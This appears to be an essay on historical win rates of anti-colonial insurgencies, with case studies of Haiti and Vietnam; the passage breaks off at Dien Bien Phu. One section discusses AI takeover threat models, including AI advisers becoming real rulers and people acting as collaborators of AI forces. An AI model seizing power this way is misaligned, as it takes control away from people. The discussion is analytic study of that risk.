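# How often anti-colonial insurgencies beat stronger occupiers, and whether the same could happen against AI forces

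## What counts as an anti-colonial insurgency, and what counts as winning

An anti-colonial insurgency is an armed revolt by people under foreign rule against the state that rules them. Since 1800, such revolts have broken out in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, usually against armies with better weapons, more money and more trained soldiers. Until the First World War, the foreign rulers usually won. Since then they have lost, or made concessions, far more often. How sharp that change looks depends on which wars one counts and what one calls a victory, and scholars could reasonably disagree about both.

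An insurgency is a protracted armed struggle by a non-state group against the authority that rules it. The Algerian National Liberation Front (FLN) waged one against France from 1954 to 1962. The word "protracted" excludes coups, and "non-state" excludes wars between governments. Guerrilla warfare is a way of fighting in which small mobile groups strike and withdraw, avoid open battle, and seek support or shelter among civilians. Spanish irregulars fought Napoleon's troops this way between 1808 and 1814. Most insurgents use guerrilla methods because they have little choice, but some go on to build regular armies, which makes their wars harder to classify. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009), a statistical study of 286 insurgencies, includes such a war if its guerrilla phase lasted longer than its conventional one, as it did in Vietnam.

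An occupier is a state that rules or fights for territory outside its own recognized borders. Britain was a colonial occupier in Aden, while the Soviet Union occupied Afghanistan as a foreign intervener. "Counterinsurgent" is a broader term for any force that fights an insurgency, including a country's own government, such as the Philippine government that crushed the Huk rebellion of 1946–51. Lyall and Wilson call this force the "incumbent". Their data set includes wars against both occupiers and home governments, so its overall win rate for insurgencies may not hold for anti-colonial ones. But it also records whether the counterinsurgent in each war was an external occupier, so the two groups can be compared.

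Some wars don't fit the label "anti-colonial insurgency" well. In Vietnam, the insurgents fought a home government in the South as well as the United States, which intervened on its side. The Boers fought a guerrilla war against Britain in South Africa, but they were descendants of European settlers and ruled over Africans themselves, so "anti-colonial" describes their opponent more than their own cause.

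Lyall and Wilson also require at least 1,000 battle deaths in total and at least 100 casualties on each side. This excludes revolts that the occupier put down with fewer than 100 casualties of its own, however many rebels died.

### Why outcomes are political

An army can win nearly every battle against guerrillas and still lose the war. Most of the occupier's soldiers can leave, but the insurgents live in the country. If the insurgents survive each defeat and can credibly threaten another rising, the occupier can expect to keep losing soldiers and money indefinitely, and its government or voters may eventually decide that the territory is not worth holding. Lyall and Wilson cite Algeria's FLN as their example of rebels who can be ineffective on the battlefield and still win by influencing politics inside France.

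For this reason they ignore the usual signs of battlefield success, such as how many insurgents die for each soldier lost, or how fast the rebels recruit. Reliable figures for either are scarce anyway. Instead, they look at what the state had conceded by the end and sort every war into one of three outcomes, defined from the counterinsurgent's side.

The state wins if it destroys the insurgents' organization or the war ends without any political concession to them. Britain won the second Boer War (1899–1902) by this definition. The result is a draw if the state grants only some of the insurgents' demands. Djibouti's government, which was not an occupier, ended a revolt by Afar rebels this way in 1994, when the rebels demobilized and two of their leaders entered the cabinet. The state loses if it gives in to all or nearly all of the demands, which can include independence or the removal of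 the state's leaders. Britain lost in this way to nationalist insurgents in Aden (1963–67).

Lyall and Wilson group draws with losses when they chart the share of wars that states won, so rebels who settled for two cabinet posts are counted with rebels who took over a country. A state's win can also be incomplete. Britain won the Boer War, but the treaty that ended it promised the defeated republics eventual self-government, and both had it by 1907.

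Defeats also differ a great deal. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a forum post by a self-described amateur, compares the Māori of New Zealand with the Aboriginal peoples of Australia. Both lost most of what they had to British settlement. But the Māori had quickly adopted firearms, built strong fortifications and had chiefs with whom Britain could negotiate, and they kept more of their land and culture and some legal standing. A weaker people that can make conquest difficult may get better terms without winning, and a three-way code will not always capture the difference. The code also leaves out the harm a war did to the population, which can be devastating even when the occupier loses.

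In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft measures each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and studies wars in which one side scores at least ten times as high as the other. He then halves the stronger side's score because great powers have commitments elsewhere, which leaves a margin of at least five to one. A side with about 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers meets the ten-to-one threshold, because the two ratios are multiplied. The score leaves out technology, which Arreguin-Toft treats as something that multiplies or divides power. Lyall and Wilson object that the ten-to-one threshold is arbitrary, and that the wars it selects include conventional wars and urban revolts as well as guerrilla wars. A victory for the "weak actor" on this list is therefore not always a victory for guerrillas.

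### The identification problem

The usual explanation for why the stronger side can't simply use its strength is that counterinsurgents struggle to tell insurgents from other civilians. Lyall and Wilson call this the identification problem, a term they take from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas.

A stronger occupier wins open battles, so insurgents who stand and fight tend to die. Insurgents therefore learn to break into small groups, put their weapons away between attacks and live among people who look and talk as they do. This leaves the occupier's firepower without an obvious target. Its soldiers may be sure that some of the men in a village are guerrillas, but they cannot tell which ones. The neighbours often can, so the occupier comes to depend on what civilians are willing to tell it.

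A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether villagers inform on insurgents. Suppose a village has 1,000 adults, of whom 20 are insurgents, and soldiers arrest 20 people at random. On average they will catch fewer than one insurgent, and everyone in the village runs a 2 percent risk of arrest. Now suppose the soldiers instead arrest 20 people named by villagers, and 15 of the names are right. An insurgent's risk rises to 75 percent, while everybody else's falls to about half of one percent. Staying out of the insurgency therefore makes villagers much safer when soldiers act on these names, but makes no difference when the arrests are random.

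The random arrests are a mild case of indiscriminate violence, which falls on whole groups or places. Selective violence targets people for what they individually did, but it can still be brutal. Lyall and Wilson describe nineteenth-century colonial armies as often brutal but well enough informed to be selective. An army that cannot be selective may make its own position worse. Lyall and Wilson argue that if the innocent are as likely to suffer as the guilty, a rational person will look to the insurgents for protection. Insurgents can exploit this by staging attacks in places they do not control, hoping the occupier will overreact and push undecided people towards them. After a reprisal, fewer people give the occupier information, so its next attack is likely to be less accurate.

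None of this guarantees that the insurgents win. Civilians may fear the guerrillas, who kill informers, as much as they fear the soldiers. An occupier can also try brute force, because a state prepared to destroy a whole population does not need to know who in it is a guerrilla. Lyall and Wilson suggest that the difficulty of identifying insurgents may explain why frustrated states so often turn to mass killing of civilians.

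Short of that, an occupier needs collaborators, local people who provide it with information, labour, administration or soldiers. Examples include a villager who supplies a name, a tax clerk, a porter and a recruit in a locally raised regiment. Colonial armies relied heavily on such regiments, which spared the occupier's own men and brought in people who knew the local languages and quarrels. Collaboration is dangerous, and whether people risk it depends partly on whether they think the occupier can protect them. Lyall and Wilson point out that soldiers who live on large isolated bases make people doubt that protection, because they do not share the dangers of the people whose help they want.

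Insurgents need sanctuary, a place, often across a border, where they can rest and rearm out of the occupier's reach. Afghan fighters used Pakistan this way against the Soviet army. A border protects them only while the occupier is unwilling to cross it, whether because of the law, the neighbour's army or the neighbour's allies. Lyall and Wilson score outside help from 0 to 2, with one point for sanctuary and one for money or arms.

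The force ratio is the number of counterinsurgents for each insurgent. If 200,000 soldiers face 10,000 guerrillas, it is 20 to 1. It differs from Arreguin-Toft's ratio of power, which takes whole populations into account. The force ratio is less precise than it looks because the number of soldiers comes from a payroll but the number of guerrillas is an estimate, and an occupier that cannot identify insurgents will have trouble counting them.

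### The question about AI

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have turned to colonial history because they disagree about how strong an AI system would have to be to take power from people. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a modest advantage might be enough. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had conquered an empire of several million. His technology and cunning were, in Kokotajlo's phrase, "better but not that much better" than his opponents', and in the final assault at least 80,000 local allies fought beside some 1,000 Spaniards. Readers objected that smallpox was a large part of the reason he won. Kokotajlo at first partly agreed, then read further and withdrew the concession. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also hold that people could lose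 control even if AI did not surpass them in every domain. But many colonized peoples later threw off rulers who were still richer and better armed, and these cases can be offered as evidence that a loss of control to AI could be reversed too. Whether it could be reversed matters because Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost its meaningful influence over the long-term future and has no realistic way to restore it. The time a reversal takes also matters, since Mexico did not become independent until 1821, three centuries after the conquest.

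Who rules also matters. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes AI systems that seize power for themselves from a group of people who use AI to seize it. AI forces, meaning armed or policing forces that AI systems mainly direct, could serve either. A few people ruling through AI would still have human fears and rivalries, and perhaps a public to answer to; an AI system acting for itself might have none of these. One kind of rule could turn into the other. Kokotajlo imagines a human faction that wins a war with the help of AI advisers, which end up as the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. The people who obey would be collaborators in the colonial sense. Bales describes a middle range of ability in which AI can rule people but still benefits from their labour or is threatened by their resistance. Weaker systems could not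 take power, and much stronger ones would gain little from ruling us and face little threat from us. Bales leaves open whether the middle range exists at all. Colonial occupiers were in something like that position, because they were strong enough to rule but needed local labour and information and could be harmed by the people they governed. The things that helped insurgents against them included the occupier's need for informers, deaths among its soldiers, opinion in its home country and a safe border. The question is how many of these would remain if AI ran the occupying force.

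## How often the revolts won: counts since 1800

Among the guerrilla wars that scholars have counted, colonial powers and foreign interveners lost 16 percent outright before the First World War and 57 percent after it. Governments fighting rebels at home lost 11 percent before the war and 27 percent after it. These figures come from *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (MacDonald 2013), which sorted the wars in Lyall and Wilson's data by who was fighting the insurgents and classed 116 of them as colonial.

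In the nineteenth century, rebels had similarly poor chances whether their ruler was foreign or not. Their chances have since improved in both kinds of war, but much more against occupiers. Several better-known counts find a similar change, though most mix anti-colonial revolts with other wars, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

### The main counts

Lyall and Wilson's own headline figures separate great powers from other states. Great powers won 81 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 percent after it. Other states won 80 percent before the war and 33 percent after it. The win rate was highest between 1850 and 1875, so some of the decline came before 1914.

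Great-power status is a poor guide to whether a state was an occupier. The list of great powers comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars since 1816. It includes Russia and China, which have both fought insurgents inside their own borders, but not Portugal, which fought insurgents in Africa, or the Netherlands, which fought them in Indonesia.

Arreguin-Toft's 2005 book counts 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger, judged by population and army size. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them. Its win rate fell from 88 percent in 1800–49 (34 wars) to 79 percent in 1850–99 (78 wars), 65 percent in 1900–49 (43 wars) and 49 percent in 1950–99 (43 wars).

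*Why Foreign Counterinsurgency Campaigns Fail* (Butler 2009) covers only campaigns by foreign powers. It uses the Correlates of War list of "extra-state" wars, which a state fights against a non-state opponent outside its own territory. Foreign powers won 78 of 91 such campaigns (86 percent) between 1816 and 1944, and 5 of 17 (29 percent) between 1945 and 1997. The second figure is imprecise because there are so few recent cases. If the 17 campaigns were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 53 percent, still far below 86.

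Insurgents won 41 percent of the time in a database of 63 insurgencies since the Second World War, compiled by the Dupuy Institute, an American research group that collects data on past wars. In *Six Reasons Insurgencies Lose*, the historian Stoker cites the figure as evidence against the popular belief that guerrillas always win.

| Count | Wars included | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
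| MacDonald, colonial powers and foreign interveners | Guerrilla wars | Lost 16% before the First World War | Lost 57% after it |
| MacDonald, domestic governments | Guerrilla wars | Lost 11% before the First World War | Lost 27% after it |
| Lyall and Wilson, great powers | Guerrilla wars | Won 81% before the First World War | Won 40% after it |
| Lyall and Wilson, other states | Guerrilla wars | Won 80% before the First World War | Won 33% after it |
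| Arreguin-Toft, strong side | Wars of any type between very unequal sides | Won 88% in 1800–49 | Won 49% in 1950–99 |
| Butler, foreign powers | Wars against non-state opponents abroad | Won 86% in 1816–1944 | Won 29% in 1945–97 |
| Dupuy Institute, insurgents | Insurgencies since the Second World War | No figure | Won 41% |

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement is about draws. Lyall and Wilson have full data on 135 wars since 1945, and the state won only 45 of them, or a third, which seems like a good record for insurgents. Stoker concludes from the Dupuy figure that insurgencies generally lose. These claims can both be right because some wars end in compromise. If states win 33 percent of these wars and insurgents win 41 percent, the other 26 percent are draws, and each side usually fails to win. The 26 percent is only a rough guide because the two samples differ.

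MacDonald's percentages evidently don't count draws as losses. After the First World War, at least 60 percent of the wars in the data ended without a victory for the state, whatever its rank. If MacDonald had counted all of these wars as losses, at least one of his two groups would have lost 60 percent or more, and neither did. His 57 percent is therefore more impressive for the insurgents, because it covers only wars in which they got all or nearly all of what they wanted.

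Arreguin-Toft's 2001 article, which lists 197 wars, counts stalemates and unfinished wars, including Korea, as defeats for the strong side. Many of the listed wars were not revolts. The article counts Japan's defeat of Russia in 1904–05 and Israel's defeat of its Arab neighbours in 1967 as victories for the weak side. About a third of the listed wars that began in 1950 or later were between states.

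European empires did much worse in their final wars than the near-even split that Arreguin-Toft finds for 1950–99 suggests. Thirteen wars on the 2001 list were fought against European colonial rulers and began in 1945 or later. The colonial power won three of them, in Madagascar, Malaya and Kenya. Butler's 17 campaigns include twelve of the same wars, and the colonial power won two of those.

The lists differ by one victory because they disagree about Kenya. British forces had largely beaten the Mau Mau rebels by 1956, but Kenya became independent in 1963, so whether Britain won depends on the date at which one judges the outcome. Two other wars are also hard to score. The Correlates of War data count Morocco's campaign in Western Sahara as a defeat, although Morocco still holds the territory. They count Indonesia's campaign in East Timor as a victory, although resistance went on and the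 territory became independent in 2002. Butler follows the data but says in his notes that all three verdicts are questionable, and Arreguin-Toft's list reverses all three. Depending on how one decides them, foreign powers won between 4 and 7 of Butler's 17 campaigns, or 24 to 41 percent. Even 41 percent is less than half the rate before 1945.

Outside intervention also makes it harder to classify who won. On the 2001 list, Spain beat the Cuban rebels of 1895–98 but lost to the Filipino rebels of 1896–98, although it lost both colonies by losing a war with the United States in 1898. The Filipinos then fought the Americans and lost. The result therefore depends on whether one counts revolts against Spain or peoples who became free.

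The power threshold matters less than one might expect for the large modern wars. Arreguin-Toft calculates that the United States and its allies outweighed North Vietnam by about 53 to 1, even after he halves the American side's score. But the measure ignores technology, so a colony with a large population can fail to qualify as weak however badly armed it is. That may be why his list omits the Indian rebellion of 1857, one of the largest risings against European rule in the nineteenth century. Britain crushed it, so including it would make the early record slightly more one-sided.

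A more serious problem is that some of these wars were conquests. The 2001 list includes Britain's 1879 war with the Zulu kingdom and its three wars with Burma, but most of the people Britain fought in them were not yet its subjects. Butler's recent cases include India's takeover of Hyderabad in 1948 and China's takeover of Tibet in 1950–51, which are two of the five victories for foreign powers. Butler notes that the real guerrilla war in Tibet came later, from 1956 to 1974. When a list has more conquests early on and more revolts later, the falling win rate partly reflects the difference between taking a territory and holding it. Lyall and Wilson reduce this problem by counting only wars in which the weaker side fought as guerrillas, though people resisting conquest can do that too.

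These problems affect the size of the change much more than its direction. I would rely mostly on MacDonald's figures for anti-colonial wars and use Butler's to check them.

### Revolts missing from the record

Lyall and Wilson found 105 cases from before 1900 and call this "surely an undercount". They left out wars where the sources were unclear about how the two sides fought or how many people died. They suspect that the gaps are worst where a state completely destroyed the insurgents and their society, since such people leave few records.

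Lyall and Wilson's data contain 119 wars from 1800 to 1917, and states won roughly 95 of them. If colonial armies also crushed 100 revolts that are missing from the data, states would have won about 195 of 219 wars, or 89 percent, and the share in which insurgents gained anything would fall from 20 percent to 11. The figure of 100 is invented, but there is little doubt that including the missing revolts would lower the insurgents' share. This would sharpen the contrast with the twentieth century, as Lyall and Wilson point out.

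Scholars also disagree about which of the better-documented wars belong in a count. Lyall and Wilson started from four existing data sets and added cases from military encyclopedias. Nearly half of their 286 insurgencies appear in none of the four. They also excluded more than half of the civil wars on the Correlates of War list because the wars did not meet their criteria or there was too little evidence.

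Other revolts are missing because they never began. People who could see that a revolt was hopeless often did not rebel, so the 16 percent covers only revolts by people who thought the risk worth taking or were too desperate to care. If that is right, the chances in a typical colony were worse. But occupiers could also pick their battles, which MacDonald lists among the advantages of nineteenth-century colonial powers. An empire that avoided the hardest opponents would have a better record than its strength alone would explain.

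After 1945 the omissions partly have the opposite effect. Britain left India in 1947 and Ghana in 1957 without fighting a war of independence. Neither departure appears in a data set of insurgencies, though both ended foreign rule. Some of these withdrawals may have happened because the occupier expected a revolt it could not easily beat, and a win rate for wars does not count victories of that kind.

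### One revolt or one colony

All of these counts treat each war as a separate case. Counting by colony is more natural for asking whether foreign rule can be thrown off at all, because a people can end it with one success after several failures.

The difference can be large. At the early rate, each revolt has a 16 percent chance of success and an 84 percent chance of failure. If a colony revolts four times and each attempt is independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.84⁴, or about 50 percent, so the chance of at least one success is also about 50 percent. An occupier facing four revolts in each colony would therefore expect to lose about half its colonies, even though it would win the great majority of its wars. The chance of at least one success would be 29 percent with two revolts and 75 percent with eight.

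Arreguin-Toft lists four wars in Algeria against France. The French won those of 1839–47, 1856–57 and 1871–72 and lost the last, in 1954–62. The Algerians therefore won 25 percent of their wars, but a count by colony would record Algeria as a success. On the same list, the Ashanti, in what is now Ghana, lost all four of their wars against Britain between 1824 and 1896. They also lost a 1900 uprising that the list omits. British rule over them ended anyway in 1957, without another war.

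But the 50 percent figure assumes the revolts were independent, and they probably weren't. Some colonies were harder to free than others, perhaps because they were small, close to the occupier's main bases, or divided among peoples who distrusted one another. These conditions tended to stay the same from one revolt to the next. Suppose half of all colonies had a 30 percent chance of success in each revolt and the other half had a 2 percent chance. The average is still 16 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen colony succeeds at least once in four attempts drops from 50 percent to 42. In the extreme case, where a colony's situation fully determines the result, the chance stays at 16 percent however many times it revolts.

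One revolt also affects the next. A defeat can kill the leaders, cost the survivors their weapons and land, and lead the occupier to build new roads and garrisons. It can also teach people how to fight and give their children a grievance. The occupier learns from it as well. It isn't clear which effects were usually larger, and the balance surely varied.

The assumption also fails for a third reason, which is that the odds of success rose so much after the First World War. With three revolts at the early rate of 16 percent and one at the later rate of 57 percent, as in Algeria's sequence, the chance of at least one success rises to about 75 percent. Most of that comes from the last attempt. On these numbers, surviving as a people until conditions improved added more to the chance of success than any single early revolt.

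So the record looks more hopeful for the colonized when counted by colony, though I doubt it is as hopeful as the simple calculation suggests. Counting this way also leaves out the harm done by long or failed wars. More than a century passed between the first Algerian war on the list and the end of the last, and a people destroyed by its occupier can't revolt again.

### Afghanistan, Syria and the record to 2026

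Lyall and Wilson excluded wars that were still unresolved at the start of 2006, so their data omit the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Arreguin-Toft's 2005 book includes both. The strong side won 141 of the 198 wars in his four half-century groups, but his overall figure is 71.5 percent of 200 wars, or 143 wins. The two extra wars are Afghanistan (2002) and Iraq (2003), so he must have scored both as victories for the stronger side.

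That reading was reasonable at the time, because the Taliban had lost power quickly in 2001 and Saddam Hussein's government had fallen within weeks. But in August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul as American forces were leaving, and the government the United States had supported for twenty years collapsed. By Lyall and Wilson's rules, this was clearly a loss for the counterinsurgent. Iraq is harder to classify, because American troops withdrew in 2011 but the political system set up under the occupation survived.

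Adding Afghanistan to Butler's list as a defeat would lower the foreign powers' success rate since 1945 only from 29 percent to 28. The case is more useful as a warning against judging wars too early. An occupier can appear to have won for years before it loses, so a data set that closes a war soon after the main fighting may wrongly count it as a win for the occupier.

Afghanistan was also a civil war, since most of the soldiers fighting the Taliban were Afghans. Rebel victories in civil wars are a separate, larger set of cases, and most did not involve occupation. James Fearon and David Laitin, whose figures Butler cites, counted about 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, and only 13 of them were colonial. A success rate for civil wars therefore mostly measures how often rebels beat their own governments.

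Estimates of that rate vary widely. Thaler (2026), in *When Rebels Win*, says that rebels have taken over the state, or broken away to found a new one, in around a quarter of civil wars since 1945. Wedgwood Young and Florea (2025), in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*, cite other researchers' figures ranging from about 10 percent to as much as a third, with 21 percent in the Correlates of War data. They attribute the spread to different definitions of rebel victory. Some victors take the capital largely on their own, while others owe their success to a foreign army or share it with rival rebel groups whom they must then fight.

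MacDonald's 27 percent success rate for rebels against domestic governments since the First World War falls within this range. His 57 percent rate for rebels against occupiers is well above it. Rebels have thus won about twice as often against foreigners as against their own rulers, so the civil-war rate is not a sound estimate for anti-colonial revolts, or the reverse.

Syria is the most prominent recent case. In late 2024 the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, with Turkish support, brought down Bashar al-Assad's government in a short offensive after more than a decade of war. Thaler correctly treats this as a rebel victory in a civil war. But Russian forces had fought for Assad, so a researcher who counts foreign interveners separately, as MacDonald does, would also have to decide whether Russia lost a war there.

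## Case histories of success: Haiti, Vietnam and Algeria

Haiti, Vietnam and Algeria are probably the best-known victories of colonized peoples over stronger armies, and they came about in different ways. In Haiti, the French lost most of their army and then their route home. In Vietnam, the insurgents built an army that could capture cities. In Algeria, the French had nearly defeated the guerrillas by 1960 but still gave up the country two years later.

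If Haiti, Vietnam or Algeria won without a particular condition, that condition wasn't essential to victory. But comparing only successful revolts can't show that a condition they share made the difference, because failed revolts may have had it too.

### Haiti, 1791–1804

In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, grew about two-fifths of the world's sugar and more than half of its coffee. About half a million slaves did the work. History Today's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt* puts the rest of the population at 30,000 whites and 30,000 free people of colour.

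That August, slaves on the northern plain revolted, burned the plantations and killed many of the whites they found there. France could not suppress them, and in 1793 it went to war with Britain and Spain, which both sent troops into the colony. French commissioners there abolished slavery that year, largely because they needed the rebels as soldiers against the two empires, and the government in Paris confirmed the decision in February 1794. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who commanded black troops for Spain, then changed sides and fought for France.

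Britain occupied much of the west of the colony for five years. Planters welcomed its troops, and it enlisted at least 7,000 slaves as soldiers. But Geggus finds in *The British Invasion* that this army made little headway against Louverture and the mixed-race general André Rigaud. By mid-1796 the British government accepted that it could not win. It stayed two more years because it feared that withdrawing might endanger slavery in its own colonies, and left in 1798 when the occupation had become too expensive.

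Britain sent 20,200 soldiers, and about 12,700 of them died. Geggus (1979), in *Yellow Fever in the 1790s*, attributes about 95 percent of these deaths to disease, much of it yellow fever. The mosquito that carries the virus breeds in water containers in towns and rarely flies more than 100 metres. Survivors are immune for life. Most people who grew up in the colony had caught a mild case in childhood, while soldiers fresh from Europe had no immunity and lived packed together in the ports.

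In peacetime the French garrison had lost about 6 percent of its men a year, and less than 3 percent by 1786. Most British regiments in the 1790s lost between 50 and 75 percent, so the climate alone does not explain their deaths. Geggus attributes the difference to war, which crowded thousands of newcomers together, put camps where generals wanted them and left soldiers with bad food, poor medical care and too much drink.

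Disease does not always save the defender. About 40 percent of the British troops who attacked Havana in 1762 died of it within five months, but the British still took the city. At Cartagena in 1741, some 70 percent of a British and American force died, and the siege failed. Fever helps defenders who can hold out until it weakens the attackers, and Louverture planned his next war on that basis.

### The French expedition of 1802

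By 1801 Louverture ruled the whole colony. He professed loyalty to France, but he had signed treaties with Britain and issued a constitution that made him governor for life. Napoleon Bonaparte, then First Consul of France, used a truce with Britain to send an army under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc, to remove him. The historian Girard calculates that two-thirds of the French navy took part. Bonaparte wanted the fleet to leave in the autumn so that the army could fight before the summer fevers. Contrary winds delayed it, and the main squadron did not arrive until the end of January.

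In *El virus mortífero*, a study based on French colonial archives, Murgueitio Manrique (2025) counts about 28,500 French soldiers and sailors in the colony by mid-February, against some 20,650 men under Louverture. Louverture ordered his generals to burn the ports, retreat to the mountains and wait for summer. Henry Christophe burned Cap Français, the main northern city, leaving only 60 of its 800 houses. The fire deprived the French of shelter, hospital space and supplies.

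The French still won the first campaign, and by June they appeared to have won the war. In late March they took Crête-à-Pierrot, the fort that guarded the rebels' mountain base, though by then they had about 4,000 dead and 4,500 men in hospital. Christophe surrendered in April, Louverture by early May and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, his most feared general, at about the same time. Leclerc let Christophe and Dessalines keep their commands in French service. In June he had Louverture arrested and shipped to France, where he died in prison the following April.

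Yellow fever had appeared in April. By Murgueitio Manrique's count, 40,061 men had reached the colony by November, of whom about 23,000 had died of fever and 7,000 in combat. Geggus gives a similar proportion, almost 25,000 lost out of 35,000 in nine months. One infantry regiment of 1,395 men had 83 fit for duty and 107 in hospital.

Historians disagree about how much of the defeat to blame on the fever. Murgueitio Manrique considers it the main cause and complains that others have treated it as secondary to the fighting. Girard accepts that it mattered but also blames the commanders. Leclerc's doctors advised him to isolate the sick, drain stagnant water and move his troops to cooler ground. They believed bad air caused the disease, but their advice would have worked against mosquitoes too. Leclerc did not follow it, and he kept his ships at anchor, where one crew lost half its men in a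 month.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because the insurgency made the fever worse. Rebels in the hills helped confine the French to the ports, where the mosquitoes were, and each month's deaths left fewer soldiers to clear the hills.

### The fear of slavery and the officers who changed sides

*Napoléon voulait-il rétablir l’esclavage en Haïti ?* (Girard, 2011) disputes the claim, made in most histories, that Bonaparte sent the expedition to restore slavery. Bonaparte's secret instructions called for free plantation workers, and he left later decisions to Leclerc, who thought he would lose the black regiments he depended on if he restored slavery. A French law of 20 May 1802 kept slavery only in colonies where it had never ended, such as Martinique.

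But Bonaparte had no objection to slavery. In July he advised his governors in Guadeloupe and Guiana to restore it when they could, and in one private letter he discussed restoring it partially in Saint-Domingue. His colonial minister, Denis Decrès, wrote to Leclerc that the time would come to return the former slaves to their "original condition". Girard makes a good case that no order to restore slavery existed. But the people of the colony had good reason to expect one, and they acted accordingly.

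In June Leclerc began to confiscate former slaves' guns. French officials and Louverture had both told them that their weapons were the only guarantee of their freedom, so many took the disarmament as the first step back to slavery. Leclerc then kept the May law secret, and people who heard of it anyway suspected a hidden clause about Saint-Domingue. In August a frigate carrying black deportees from Guadeloupe anchored at Cap Français. Some swam ashore and described what the French army was doing in Guadeloupe, where its general had already brought back the whip. Leclerc denied that he planned anything similar, but few people would disarm on a promise he could break once they had. He wrote to Decrès that men now died "with an incredible fanaticism", laughing at death, and that the women did the same.

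The fever made Leclerc more dependent on the black troops who were most likely to desert him. By Girard's account, he had only 1,500 healthy men at the end of the summer and relied on Dessalines, Christophe and others to put down the revolt. Ordinary black auxiliaries in the north deserted in large numbers in late August, and the generals followed in October.

By then Leclerc had decided that he could hold the colony only by exterminating much of its population. He proposed to Bonaparte killing half the black people on the plains and all those in the mountains except children under twelve. Girard reports that his forces drowned up to 4,000 people at Cap Français, including a whole black regiment still in French service. Once loyalty no longer protected black soldiers, the officers had little to gain by staying. When they left, they took men, training and knowledge of French methods with them.

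Leclerc died of yellow fever in November. His successor, Donatien de Rochambeau, continued the massacres and imported hundreds of attack dogs from Cuba, according to Island Luminous, an online history of Haiti. His brutality drove the remaining mixed-race officers into an alliance with the black generals. Even so, some bands of former plantation workers fought beside the French to the end because they hated Dessalines, who had punished reluctant labourers harshly under Louverture.

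### How France lost the colony

France sent another 16,000 men in 1803, but its truce with Britain ended in May. The British navy blockaded the colony's ports, captured 45 ships in two weeks and sold powder and ammunition to the rebels, while the French garrisons went hungry. Dessalines attacked the defences of Cap Français at Vertières in November 1803, and Rochambeau abandoned the city. The British captured him at sea with his last 3,900 soldiers. Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

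Girard estimates that 50,000 to 60,000 people died on the French side. Murgueitio Manrique gives a similar total, with about 30,000 deaths from yellow fever, 21,000 from combat and wounds, and 5,000 survivors. The combat figure is probably too high. Girard counts 3,900 troops at the final evacuation and 4,200 French prisoners already in Jamaica, and several thousand more soldiers escaped to Cuba, so considerably more than 5,000 people seem to have survived. Deaths among the black and mixed-race population are much less certain, but estimates for the whole revolution reach about 200,000.

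Bonaparte kept fighting for Saint-Domingue despite heavy losses. He sent a second army after most of the first had died, and his hold on the colony ended when Britain cut the sea route. The case is clear evidence that insurgents can beat an occupier willing to accept heavy casualties. Relative to population, France lost three to four times as many men in less than two years in Saint-Domingue as it later lost in Algeria, and about six times as many as the United States lost in Vietnam.

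Bonaparte's tolerance for casualties had some limits. Girard notes that he lost interest once defeat seemed likely, and that many of the last reinforcements were deserters, invalids and foreigners. Losses this large also destroy an army even if no one at home objects, because an occupier that ignores casualties still needs replacements and a way to transport them.

Several conditions seem to have been necessary in Haiti, but most of them were not necessary elsewhere:

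- **A disease that killed the newcomers.** The French might well have held the colony without yellow fever. Illness weakened the foreign armies in Vietnam and Algeria too, but it did not destroy either of them.
- **Fear of a return to slavery.** This made surrender look worse than a war that was killing a large part of the population. Vietnamese and Algerian insurgents fought on through huge losses without facing that particular threat.
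- **The defection of trained officers.** The Algerian rebels also included veterans of the French army, but most Algerians in French uniform did not change sides during the war. In Vietnam the communists trained their own officers, and South Vietnam's army mostly fought on until it collapsed.
- **A rival navy that cut off the occupier.** No one blockaded the French in Algeria or the Americans in Vietnam. Both sets of insurgents did have foreign help, though of other kinds.

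### Vietnam: the defeat of France, 1946–1954

When France tried to take back Indochina after the Second World War, it faced a rival government under Ho Chi Minh, leader of the communist-dominated Viet Minh, who had declared Vietnam independent in September 1945. Full-scale war began in December 1946. The Viet Minh gave up the cities, kept their leaders and main bases in the northern hills, and fought mostly as guerrillas for the first few years. They survived but could not drive the French out.

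After the communists won in China in 1949, China could supply the Viet Minh with weapons and training across a border that French troops could not cross without risking a much larger war. In the autumn of 1950, about 30,000 Viet Minh regulars attacked the French posts along Route Coloniale 4, a road near that border. The French lost about 4,800 men killed or missing and abandoned most of the frontier.

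In 1951 the Viet Minh's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, overreached by sending whole divisions against the French in the open country of the Red River Delta, where French artillery and aircraft beat them back with heavy losses. The size of these losses is uncertain. For the last battle, on the Day River, Western estimates put the Viet Minh dead at 9,000, while the Viet Minh's own figure was 546. Giap went back to fighting in the hills, where the French had few roads and could not easily use their heavy weapons.

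In November 1953 French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley near Laos, and built a fortified base around an airstrip. Their commanders hoped to draw Giap into a battle that the French would win with their guns. They doubted that he could bring much heavy artillery through the mountains, or keep it firing if he did.

Giap's soldiers and porters dragged the guns along jungle tracks with ropes and pulleys, taking about seven nights per gun, and dug them into the slopes above the valley. China had supplied the 105-millimetre howitzers, which were American-made and which its communist armies had captured in the Chinese civil war. When Giap attacked on 13 March 1954, he had nearly 50,000 combat troops against a garrison of about 10,800. His guns closed the airstrip within about two weeks. After that, the French could bring in men and supplies only by parachute and could not fly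 out their wounded. The base fell on 7 May.

The Viet Minh took more than 11,000 prisoners, many of whom died in captivity. Western historians estimate that about 8,000 Viet Minh died and 15,000 were wounded, while Vietnamese figures show about 13,900 casualties in total.

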